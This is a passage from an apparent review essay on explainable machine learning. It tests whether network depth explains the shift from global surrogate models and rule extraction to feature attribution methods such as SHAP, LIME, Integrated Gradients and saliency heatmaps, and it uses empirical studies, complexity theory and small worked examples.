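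To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues put two different random relevance vectors at the last layer, propagated both down, and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means that the two patterns are identical. They tested the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which have 16 and 50 layers, and a small network with six. Almost all the modified backpropagation rules reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic relevance formula, and one variant that weights negative contributions heavily converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the positive-only rule had a median similarity above 0.999999. On VGG-16, this rule produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

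Including some negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. A common variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 still converged. Much larger weights prevented convergence in some cases but made the heatmaps noisy. Another remedy uses the basic formula for the last few layers and a modified rule for the rest. On VGG-16, the later layers could then make whole areas of the heatmap brighter or darker, but they couldn't change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, the remedy didn't solve the problem.

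This is a counterexample to premise 2. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe two methods, DeepLIFT and Deep Taylor decomposition. DeepLIFT keeps the information from later layers because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, while Deep Taylor decomposition loses more of that information as layers accumulate. Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP don't have this problem because they use either true gradients or only the network's outputs.

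### Tests that scramble the network

Sixt and colleagues started from an earlier test that doesn't require knowing how an attribution method works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmaps changed. A heatmap that looks the same can't explain what the network learned.

They ran the test in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output and randomises one more layer or block at a time until no learned weights remain, which took 17 steps for the image network Inception v3. The other version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network to memorise them. The network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new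 ones. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Randomising the network's weights substantially changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had made guided backpropagation look insensitive to the early layers too, but they confirmed that its heatmaps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

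With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because a pixel that matches the baseline always scores 0. On an MNIST digit with a black baseline, the scores therefore show the digit's shape even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

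Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that reversed the sign of every correct score would pass, since its scores would still depend on the weights. Failing is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did.

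Researchers still use the test, with changes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes a newer version that averages the results over noisy copies of each input. The result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after a vision transformer was fully randomised, only 10.9% of the top tenth of image patches in its built-in heatmap were the same as before, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two heatmaps was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, because the maps were smooth and had no negative values.

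Cascading randomisation also leaves the early layers intact until the end. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a new method's heatmap of a sea lion loses the animal's shape first and the edges only later, when the test randomises the layers that detect edges. So a heatmap that still shows edges halfway through the test may be accurate.

The old failures haven't disappeared. *Playing the Network Backward* tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and found that some heatmaps kept part of their structure even when every weight was random. The highest rank correlation on ViT-B/16 was 0.454, for a form of relevance propagation that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1. The paper also compared the routes that relevance takes through the network, using a distance that is 0 for identical sets of routes and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The routes diverged as soon as one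 layer had random weights, and the distance settled near its value for a completely random network. So the backward calculation did depend on what the network had learned, but adding up the routes to get one score per pixel hid much of the difference from users who see only the heatmap.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these heatmaps differently, as showing what information from the input the network used rather than as scores for the inputs. That might make them useful for other purposes, but premise 2 is about scores, so it still would not apply to them.

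### The formal evidence about depth

All these tests are indirect because nobody has a list of correct heatmaps to check attributions against. Complexity theory offers a way around this. Researchers can take a question about a network that has a definite answer and work out how much computation finding that answer can require.

Barceló and colleagues studied whether changing at most k features of a given input can reverse a network's output, where every feature and the output are yes-or-no. They call this problem "minimum change required". For the XOR network at (1,0), one change is enough, because changing either feature reverses the output. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find the smallest change in polynomial time by working up from the leaves. For networks, the problem is NP-complete, even with only a few layers.

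That result doesn't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones, because both are in the same class. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, the study of whether a problem's difficulty can be confined to one small number, here k. Some NP-complete problems become manageable when k is small, and theorists sort the rest into levels. Barceló and colleagues used levels that correspond to circuits of increasing depth, made of gates that output the majority vote of their inputs.

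They proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. With t = 1, a network with 6 layers is at level 10 or below. With t = 11, a network with 36 layers is at level 11 or above. If each level really is harder than the one before, as theorists generally assume for hierarchies of this kind, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6. The same argument separates 3t + 3 layers from 9t + 27 for every t. (These counts include the output layer, so the example compares 5 hidden layers with 35.)

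The theorem covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how hard a typical trained network is. The gap between the two depths also has to be large. With 33 layers, for example, the lower bound is only level 10, which doesn't rule out a tie with 6 layers.

More importantly for the argument about surrogates, the minimum-change question is about a single input. The result is formal evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain, but it concerns local explanation, which attribution is supposed to keep manageable. It does not establish how large a faithful tree has to be. If anything, it shows why a small faithful tree would be useful, since anyone who had one could answer the minimum-change question quickly for every input.

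### Why one input can be harder than all of them

It seems natural that explaining one decision should be easier than explaining a whole network. For one well-defined kind of explanation, the opposite is true. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient for one input if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A set is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists:

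| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit, no hidden layer | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Network with hidden layers | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. For instance, a single counterexample shows that a set isn't sufficient. Problems in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which theorists believe is harder, involve one search inside another, such as looking for a set for which no counterexample exists.

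The difference comes from the number of candidates. Suppose a model answers yes when at least 10 of its 20 features are on, and all 20 are on. Any 10 of them are enough to guarantee a yes, so there are 184,756 smallest sufficient sets. These are all the same size, but in a general network minimal sets vary in size, and an algorithm may have to search a huge number of them to find the smallest. Across all inputs, there is only one minimal set, because it must contain every feature that can affect the output and needs no others. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and trying to remove each one in turn, in any order. For a network with 784 inputs, this takes 784 checks, each of which may be slow, but existing software for verifying networks can attempt them.

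The pattern reverses for a single unit. For one input, we can calculate each feature's contribution from its weight and keep the largest contributions until the remaining features can't change the answer. For all inputs, we have to know whether a small weight could ever change the answer, which depends on whether some combination of the other weights comes close enough to the threshold. Hidden layers therefore make the problem harder for one input, but for all inputs it stays in the same complexity class. This result compares networks with and without hidden layers, so it doesn't show the effect of adding more layers to a network that already has some.

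The reversal also depends on which question we ask. We can check whether a feature is necessary for one decision just by changing that feature and running the network again, but checking whether it is necessary for every decision is coNP-complete.

An easier search for global feature sets does not mean that global surrogates are easy to build. The minimal global set for the XOR network is {x1, x2}, but 10 of the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs have this same set, including AND and OR. The set lists only which features the network uses, whereas a tree or rule set also shows what the network does with them. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that strict global sets often include nearly every feature, because a feature that matters for even one input in a million has to be in the set.

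They therefore also studied a looser requirement, in which fixing the features only has to preserve the output with a chosen probability. The global version is easier here too. Take the rule "yes if x1 is on or x2 is off" and the input (1,1), for which the answer is yes. If both features vary at random, the answer is still yes 75% of the time. Fixing x2 at 1 lowers this to 50%, so fixing an extra feature can make the original answer less likely. Averaged over all four inputs, however, fixing x2 raises the chance of keeping the original answer from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that this average never falls when another feature is fixed. An algorithm can therefore remove features one by one until it can remove no more. On a fixed dataset this takes polynomial time even for neural networks, whereas the corresponding problem for a single input is NP-hard.

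### Cheap scores and guaranteed answers

An attribution that takes little compute can correctly divide up the output's difference from the baseline without identifying a sufficient set of features or a smallest change that reverses the decision, the problems that Barceló and Bassan and their colleagues studied. With (0,0) as the baseline, the scores for the XOR network at (1,0) are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Yet x2 can't be ignored, because turning it on changes the output from 1 to 0. Fixing x1 at 1 therefore isn't sufficient to determine the output, and turning on x2 is one of the smallest changes that reverse the decision. In a large network, finding a sufficient set or a smallest change can require a search that no single backward pass performs.

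Guaranteeing exact attribution scores can take a lot of computation. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied exact Shapley values for binarised networks, whose weights and unit outputs can only be −1 or +1. Calculating these values remains hard when the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the width of the layers is fixed, so the obstacle for these networks is width. Sampled estimates can also be slow. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds per image even after the pixels had been grouped into 80 blocks, compared with 0.02 seconds for a gradient.

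Premise 2 is therefore right that ordinary scores still take little compute in deeper networks, but it is right about reliability only for methods that keep the information from later layers. The minimum-change theorem suggests that depth can make local explanation harder too when the answer must come with a guarantee. The argument for attribution compares surrogates, which people expect to be faithful to the whole network, with scores that nobody has checked in this way, so some of attribution's apparent advantage in deep networks comes from being held to a lower standard.

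## Was depth the reason researchers moved to attribution?

Premise 3 is a historical claim in which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the popularity of attribution as a result of how hard it is to simplify networks with many layers. If they are right, researchers should have tried surrogates on deep networks, and had trouble with them, before switching to attribution. Attribution should also be less popular for models with no hidden layers. The evidence goes against both predictions and fits other causes better.

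### The order of events

| Year | Surrogates | Attribution and other feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | first rule-extraction method | |
| 1996 | TREPAN | |
| 2001 | CRED | Breiman's importance scores for random forests |
| 2013 | | saliency maps for image networks |
| 2016 | DeepRED | LIME (also a local surrogate) |
| 2017 | | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| 2021 | ECLAIRE | |

Breiman scored a feature by shuffling its values among the examples and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's 2013 saliency maps display gradients. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still uses SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as examples of attribution.

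Rule extraction declined before deep networks became common, so depth can't have caused the decline. Researchers had also seen few surrogates fail on deep networks when they took up attribution. Saliency maps came out three years before DeepRED, one of the few decompositional methods for deep networks.

Premise 3 could still be true if researchers didn't try because they expected to fail. A belief can influence people even if it is wrong. Zilke and colleagues stated this one without evidence in 2016, and later reviews repeated it. But nobody has shown that the people who developed saliency maps, LIME or SHAP considered global surrogates and rejected them because of the number of layers.

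It isn't clear that many researchers moved from surrogate models to attribution. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted papers on explaining models at twelve major AI conferences. They found five from 2014 and three from 2015, then steady growth from 2016. Explanation was a minor topic at these conferences before that growth, so attribution did not displace a busy field of surrogate research there. Most of the people who later took up explanation may never have worked on rule extraction.

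### How common each kind of explanation is

Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues collected for 2014 to 2020, 312 introduce a new explanation method, and three quarters of these explain neural networks. Plain feature scores are the most common type of explanation, at 27%. Heatmaps come next, followed by "localization", which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant without grading it. In 64% of the papers the method explains a single output, and in 30% it describes some property of the whole model, such as which features matter overall. Only a few papers build a global surrogate. (A paper can fall into several categories.)

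Deployed systems show a similar preference. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations about the explanations they used. Feature importance was by far the most popular technique, most commonly in the form of Shapley values. No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, although some had studied them. Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to study local techniques, which makes that result less striking. They also recruited mainly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

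In more recent counts, SHAP usually comes first:

- In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight of 15 specialists had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients.
- In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), SHAP is the most common method, with 17 studies. GradCAM is second with seven.
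- For *Rule of Thumb* (2026), researchers looked for papers that use explanation methods to form scientific hypotheses. They found 56, of which 39 used SHAP. "SHAP" was one of their search terms, which probably inflates its share.
- The five "widely used" methods compared in *XAI-Arena* (2026) are SHAP, LIME, permutation importance (Breiman's shuffling), plots of how the output varies with one feature, and a method that finds small changes to an input that alter the output. None of them produces a tree or rule set for the whole model.

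How LIME is classified also affects these comparisons. Nauta and colleagues sort methods by what the user sees, so they count LIME's scores as feature importance rather than simplification. This may partly explain why they found few surrogates, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote in 2019 that rule extraction prevailed among methods that work on any model. Nauta and colleagues also put all neural networks in one category, so their figures can't show whether attribution is more common for deeper ones.

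They suggest that the pattern may arise because users care more about specific decisions or because global methods are harder to develop. They also hypothesize that researchers avoid surrogates in particular because a surrogate can match a model's outputs without sharing its internal reasoning. That concern applies equally to shallow and deep networks.

### Features without names

Deep networks became popular largely because of their success with images and text, and networks that take these inputs are hard to explain with rules, whatever their depth. A rule for a medical network can refer to age or blood pressure, but a rule for an image network has to use a condition like "pixel 412 is brighter than 0.3". This means little to a reader, because pixel 412 can be part of an ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next.

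Even a small tree can explain little when its inputs are pixels. Zilke and colleagues fitted a short, fairly faithful tree to the outputs of their MNIST network, but each of its eight conditions concerned the brightness of one pixel, so a reader learns little from it about what makes an image count as a particular digit.

Heatmaps avoid the problem because the viewer can see that the bright area covers an ear. Nauta and colleagues found that most heatmap explanations were for image data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider convolutional networks easier to explain than other models because people are good at understanding pictures. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about layers, since convolutional networks are often very deep.

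Text networks pose a similar difficulty. They turn each word into a vector, a list of often hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. An attribution method can add up the scores of all the numbers in a word's vector to get one score for the word, but there is no similar way to add up rules about the individual numbers.

One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to detect drowsy drivers on video. It trained separate deep networks to recognise signs that experts consider important, such as closed eyes and yawns, then fitted a simple model to their outputs so that anyone could see which signs had led to the final prediction. This didn't make the networks any shallower, but the simple model was readable because each of its inputs was a named sign.

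### Ready-made software

SHAP and LIME work with any model, so an engineer can try them on an existing one without redesigning or retraining it. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that approximate Shapley values are simple to deploy. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) lists summary, dependence and force plots among SHAP's strengths.

The ability to work with any model can't be the whole reason, because TREPAN had it in 1996. The software packages also can't explain why researchers developed saliency maps earlier, and the packages' popularity may itself reflect a demand for feature scores. Software better explains the period after 2017, when many people who had never worked on explanation methods began to use them.

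The specialists in language processing named SHAP and LIME slightly more often than gradient methods. In their general forms, SHAP and LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs, as TREPAN does. If people preferred attribution because it copes well with layers, the backward methods should be the most popular, since they were designed for layered networks. The specialists' choices are therefore also evidence against premise 3, but only modest evidence, because the sample is small and some versions of SHAP do work through the layers.

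### Questions about single decisions

A person who is refused a loan wants reasons, and a list of feature scores seems to supply them. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to one company that needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions and another that needed explanations to answer complaints. They also point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed that the EU's AI Act include a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

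The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, after all the attribution methods in the table had appeared, which limits how much of the move to attribution it can explain. Its wording doesn't clearly favour attribution either, since a set of rules arguably describes "the logic involved" better than a list of scores does.

Customers were also a small part of the audience for explanations. Most of the deployed explanations that Bhatt and colleagues studied were for engineers checking their own models. Engineers often have questions about the whole model. For example, data scientists who had not yet adopted any explanation method wanted to find the regions of the input space where a model performed worse than average. Banks have to audit whole models before using them.

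Some organisations tried to answer such questions by combining local scores. A firm that explained credit models planned to average Shapley values over everyone with the same outcome, to show which feature mattered most among people refused a loan. The company that analysed videos of drivers could not usefully average heatmaps across its 100 million frames, because a given pixel shows different things in different frames. Users of attribution did want explanations of single decisions, but many would have welcomed a global explanation as well.

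### Models with no hidden layers

Random forests and gradient boosting have no hidden layers, so looking at them is the clearest way to separate depth from these other causes. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If hidden layers were the main reason for using attribution, people would have much less use for it with these models.

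In practice, feature scores are very common for such models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the reported uses of AI, and transformer-based models came second with 10%. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and the most popular were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). Feature importance here means a general ranking of features, so only the SHAP figure concerns attribution in the sense of scores for one output.

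The published figures don't show which method the firms applied to which model. But the firms probably didn't reserve SHAP for neural networks, since their most common model was gradient boosting. SHAP also suits trees particularly well because, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, TreeSHAP makes exact values practical for them.

Research on predicting which startups will succeed shows the same preference. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of that research, reports that SHAP has become the mainstream technique, but that many studies still rely on the importance scores built into tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees). Users of these models were already scoring features before SHAP existed.

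Tree ensembles also show that unnamed features can't be the only reason for the move to attribution. Financial data mostly consists of named quantities such as income and age, and each tree in an ensemble is already a set of rules about them. A single small tree fitted to the ensemble's outputs can also serve as a global surrogate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe this method and report that simplification and feature relevance are the two most common approaches to explaining tree ensembles. SHAP's popularity among firms that use these models is easier to explain by its convenience and the demand for reasons for single decisions.

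Support vector machines provide a second comparison. They have no hidden layers and classify inputs by drawing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class, often after a mathematical transformation of the inputs. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that simplification methods for these models are, on average, much older than local explanations. The order is the same for neural networks, but an increase in the number of layers can't explain it for support vector machines. In one application, chemists coloured the atoms of a molecule by the weights of a *linear* support vector machine to help them decide how to modify a potential drug. The heatmap was useful even though a linear model is already about as simple as a surrogate could be.

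Attribution may have first become popular because of deep networks and then spread to other models because it was fashionable. The comparison can't rule this out for SHAP, which appeared when deep learning was already dominant. This explanation is less plausible for Breiman's scores, which came twelve years before saliency maps.

Tree ensembles are also a poor test of whether size matters, because an ensemble of several hundred trees is too large to read. People may turn to feature scores whenever a model is large, whatever its type. This would fit the evidence on premise 1, which pointed to the number of units rather than the number of layers.

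### How much depth can explain

Depth probably had its strongest direct effect on decompositional rule extraction. In 2016, anyone describing an image network unit by unit had good reason to fear that the rules would multiply from layer to layer. Pedagogical methods were available and did not have this problem, so depth can explain why researchers avoided decompositional methods but not why they neglected other surrogates.

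Depth also had an indirect effect. Deep networks made it possible to classify photographs and translate text accurately, so people had many more models with unnamed features to explain. But rules about pixels would be just as uninformative for an image network with a single hidden layer, so this effect came from the tasks that deep networks made possible, not from any difficulty in simplifying their layers. Premise 3, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state it, accounts for at most a small part of the rise of attribution.

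## What does a surrogate state that a list of feature scores leaves out?

Attribution might adequately replace surrogates, as premise 4 requires, even if researchers adopted it for reasons other than depth. Many attribution methods themselves fit a small surrogate around a single input. But that surrogate usually holds for far fewer inputs than a tree fitted to the whole network. It also consists of one number per feature, so it can't express conditions or combinations of features.

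### Attribution as a small surrogate

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular attribution methods all look for a linear model g that imitates the network f on variations of one input. Each method minimises the average of a loss, which measures the gap between f and g, over its own set of variations:

| Method | How it varies the input | What g has to match |
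|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random changes | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | larger random changes | slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | larger random changes | outputs |
| Gradient × input | scales it by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scales it by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |
| LIME | switches off sets of features, with more weight on smaller changes | outputs |
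| KernelSHAP | switches off sets of features, with Shapley's weights | outputs |

For Integrated Gradients, the surrogate g has one fixed slope per feature, while the network's slopes vary along the line from the baseline to the input. The fixed slope with the smallest average squared error is the average of the network's slopes along that line, which the method calculates. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't fit this scheme because their scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes.

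Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, argue that Shapley values are not a local approximation, because the values don't depend on how the network behaves close to the input. They are right in the ordinary sense of "local". For the XOR network at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the calculation uses only the outputs at the four corners of the unit square. KernelSHAP does fit a linear model, as Han and colleagues say, but partly to inputs as far away as the baseline.

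If attributions are small linear models, we can check them as we would check a tree, by comparing outputs. These are the models that different methods produce for the XOR network at (1,1), with each model's constant set so that it is right at (1,1):

| Model | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0,0): g = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
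| Gradient: g = 2 − x1 − x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-leaf tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 because the output's slope with respect to each feature is 1 on the first half of the line from (0,0) to (1,1) and −1 on the second half. The Shapley values are also 0 because each feature raises the output from 0 to 1 when added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 when added second, and these changes average to 0. A network that always outputs 0 would get the same scores, but the tree shows that switching off either input of the XOR network changes its output to 1.

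A better algorithm of the same kind would not help. Any complete method that treats the two features alike must give each a score of 0, because the features play identical roles and their scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is 0 here. The gradient shows that the output is sensitive to both features, with a slope of −1 for each, but only because it isn't complete. The linear model it defines is also wrong by 2 at (0,0).

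### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues generalise this trade-off in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple models that a method may use, such as linear ones. Its distance from the network is the worst error of the best model in the class:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over all inputs x of the error of g at x)

The theorem states that, however well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood of an input, its worst error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d(f, G). To prove it, Han and colleagues find the input where the explanation is most wrong. The error there is at least d(f, G), because no model in the class has a smaller worst error. They then define the second neighbourhood as the straight line between the two inputs.

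For linear models of the XOR network, d is ½ if we measure error as the absolute difference. Any linear model's outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). The network's sums are 0 and 2, so the model must be wrong by at least ½ at one of the corners. The theorem also applies to trees of limited size. The four-leaf tree matches the network at all four corners but is wrong on a quarter of the square. The theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails close to its input, because the second neighbourhood may have to extend a long way.

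The choice of neighbourhood can decide which method looks best. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network with three hidden layers, trained to predict life expectancy from data about countries. They then changed the features with the lowest scores, which should barely affect the output if the scores are right. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Differences between neighbourhoods may also explain this result.

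### Coverage and thresholds

A path through a tree lists the conditions under which its answer applies. A list of scores includes none, so the user has to guess which other inputs it covers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also invented LIME, call this problem "unclear coverage" in *Anchors* (2018). In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive score in a film review that contains "not bad". A reader might conclude that "not" generally makes the model more favourable, which is wrong for a review that contains "not good".

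To measure the effect, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applies the LIME explanation of one case to every other case. On datasets about income, reoffending and loans, this user predicted a neural network's answers correctly between 65.7% and 79.6% of the time. Although it is clear which inputs a simple tree covers, Ribeiro and colleagues also criticise global surrogates, because the tree can mislead people on inputs where it differs from the network, and nothing in it marks those inputs.

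Scores also omit thresholds. Suppose an applicant's credit rating gets a score of −0.3 in a decision to refuse a loan. The rating counted against the applicant, but the score doesn't show what rating would have been high enough. For a model of loan defaults, Ribeiro and colleagues extracted the rule that a rating of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". An applicant with a rating of 640 can see from this rule how far away the threshold is.

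### Interactions between features

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two models at the input (1,1,1):

- f₁ = x1 + x2 + x3
- f₂ = x1 + 2·x2·x3

Both models output 3, and if the features are independent and average 0, every Shapley value is 1 in both. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 increases f₁ to 4 and f₂ to 5. The scores match because, as Bordt and von Luxburg prove, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. They conclude that a single list of Shapley values isn't enough to tell whether a model adds up separate effects or relies on complicated interactions.

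When a feature's interactions have the opposite sign to its separate effect, its score can be close to 0. Kumar and colleagues found this in a small model that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. When the light level is 320 and the hour is 10, the light reading raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.04, which makes light look almost irrelevant. The model was a decision tree with at most three levels of splits, so a reader could have followed its conditions instead.

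Eight-input parity is an extreme case. If the baseline is the average over all 256 inputs, the expected output is ½ unless all eight features are known, because a single unknown feature leaves odd and even equally likely. Only the last feature to be added changes the expected output, by +½ or −½, and each feature is last in an eighth of the orderings. All eight Shapley values are therefore 1/16 for each of the 128 odd inputs and −1/16 for each of the 128 even ones.

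Two very different functions can produce the same scores. When all eight inputs are on, the parity network outputs 0 and every feature scores −1/16. The same is true of a model that outputs the share of inputs that are off. If we switch off one input, the parity network outputs 1, while the other model outputs only 1/8. DeepRED's 128 rules give the parity function in full, so a reader can tell it apart from the other model.

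### What would change the outcome

To find out how to reverse a decision, a person can find a leaf in the tree with the other answer and compare the conditions on the two paths. Feature scores are a poor guide to reversing a decision, as the XOR network at (1,1) showed, and they can be misleading even when the model has no interactions. Kumar and colleagues consider linear models of correlated features. For example, suppose the model is 3·x1 + x2, the input is (1,1), and an absent feature takes its expected value given the other. If the features have correlation α, their Shapley values are 3 − α and 1 + α. Both approach 2 as α approaches 1, although changing x1 still affects the output three times as much as changing x2 by the same amount.

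Counterfactual methods look for changes that would reverse a decision, but *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that they typically don't measure how much each change contributes. Its method divides the move from the old input to the new one into small steps and uses Shapley values to share out the improvement among them, including the part due to interactions. Sarpong and Commey add a warning that also applies to trees. Neither a score nor a rule about the model shows what would happen if somebody changed a feature in the real world. For instance, a higher income might also alter an applicant's debts, and more than one of the model's inputs would then change.

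### Concepts inside the network

Scores for input features also leave out what the network computes between input and output. Only some surrogates describe these steps. DeepRED's intermediate rules for the parity network describe its successive XORs, though the merged rules mention only the inputs. TREPAN's trees also leave out the intermediate steps.

Attribution can recover part of this content. Zhang and colleagues note that many attribution methods can explain a hidden unit's value instead of the final output. They also describe a way to score a concept, such as stripes in a network that recognises zebras. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, finds a plane that separates the two groups in the space of a hidden layer's values, and measures how much the "zebra" output responds to movement at right angles to that plane. Somebody has to think of stripes first, so the method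 can test a suspected concept but doesn't list the concepts the network uses.

### Properties of the whole model

An auditor may want to know whether a model ever uses a protected attribute, such as gender. Kumar and colleagues give an example of a model that decides university admissions from gender and department alone:

f = g + d − 2·d·g

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other, and the university admits anyone for whom f is above 0. Kumar and colleagues calculate the Shapley values for a woman who applies to the first department. The same method gives the other three rows, if both features average 0 and are independent:

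| Applicant | f | Decision | Score for gender | Score for department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first department | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Man, first department | 2 | admit | 0 | 2 |
| Woman, second department | 2 | admit | 2 | 0 |
| Man, second department | −4 | refuse | −2 | −2 |

Gender alone determines who gets into the first department, yet it scores 0 for everyone who applies there. An auditor who checked the scores for that department alone would find no sign of discrimination. A two-level tree would show that the department admits men and refuses women.

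Bassan and colleagues formalize this kind of property. They call a feature redundant for one input if no minimal sufficient set of features contains it, and globally redundant if this is true of every input. A protected attribute such as gender should be globally redundant. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, checking redundancy is harder for a single input than for all inputs, in both trees and neural networks. So an auditor doesn't make the check easier by testing many inputs one at a time. A surrogate that doesn't include gender shows that the network ignores it only if the surrogate's fidelity is perfect, since the network could still use gender on inputs where the two disagree.

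### Averaging and clustering the scores

The simplest fix is to average the scores over many inputs. Users usually average absolute values, since positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel out. This ranks the features globally but doesn't show what the model does with them. For XOR, with the average over all four inputs as the baseline, every score is ¼ or −¼, so the mean absolute score is ¼ for both features. For AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are on, the scores range from −⅜ to ⅜, but the mean absolute score is also ¼ for both features. Averaging over a thousand inputs also takes a thousand times as much computation as scoring one.

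Plotting each feature's scores against its values preserves more information than a list of scores does. Bordt and von Luxburg studied generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They proved that the Shapley values trace those curves exactly, provided that the values substituted for absent features are chosen without regard to correlations between features. The plot therefore shows thresholds, such as a jump in the risk of default at a credit rating of 649. In a test on a model of this type, KernelSHAP's estimates lay almost exactly on the true curve. When features interact, however, people with the same credit rating get different scores, and the points scatter around the curve without showing which other feature is responsible.

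Clustering sorts heatmaps or other attributions into groups of similar ones. Zhang and colleagues list one such method, SpRAy, as a way to explain groups of inputs or the whole network. Clustering can show that a network handles some inputs differently from others, which an average would hide. Somebody still has to work out what each group has in common, and inputs with the same scores don't necessarily have the same explanation. With baseline (0,0), the XOR network's scores at (0,0) and (1,1) are identical, so the two inputs fall into the same cluster. The parity scores form two clusters, one for odd inputs and one for even inputs, which the outputs already distinguish.

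### Adding scores for interactions

Interaction indices give scores to sets of features as well as to single features. In the notation for Shapley values, the interaction between two features is

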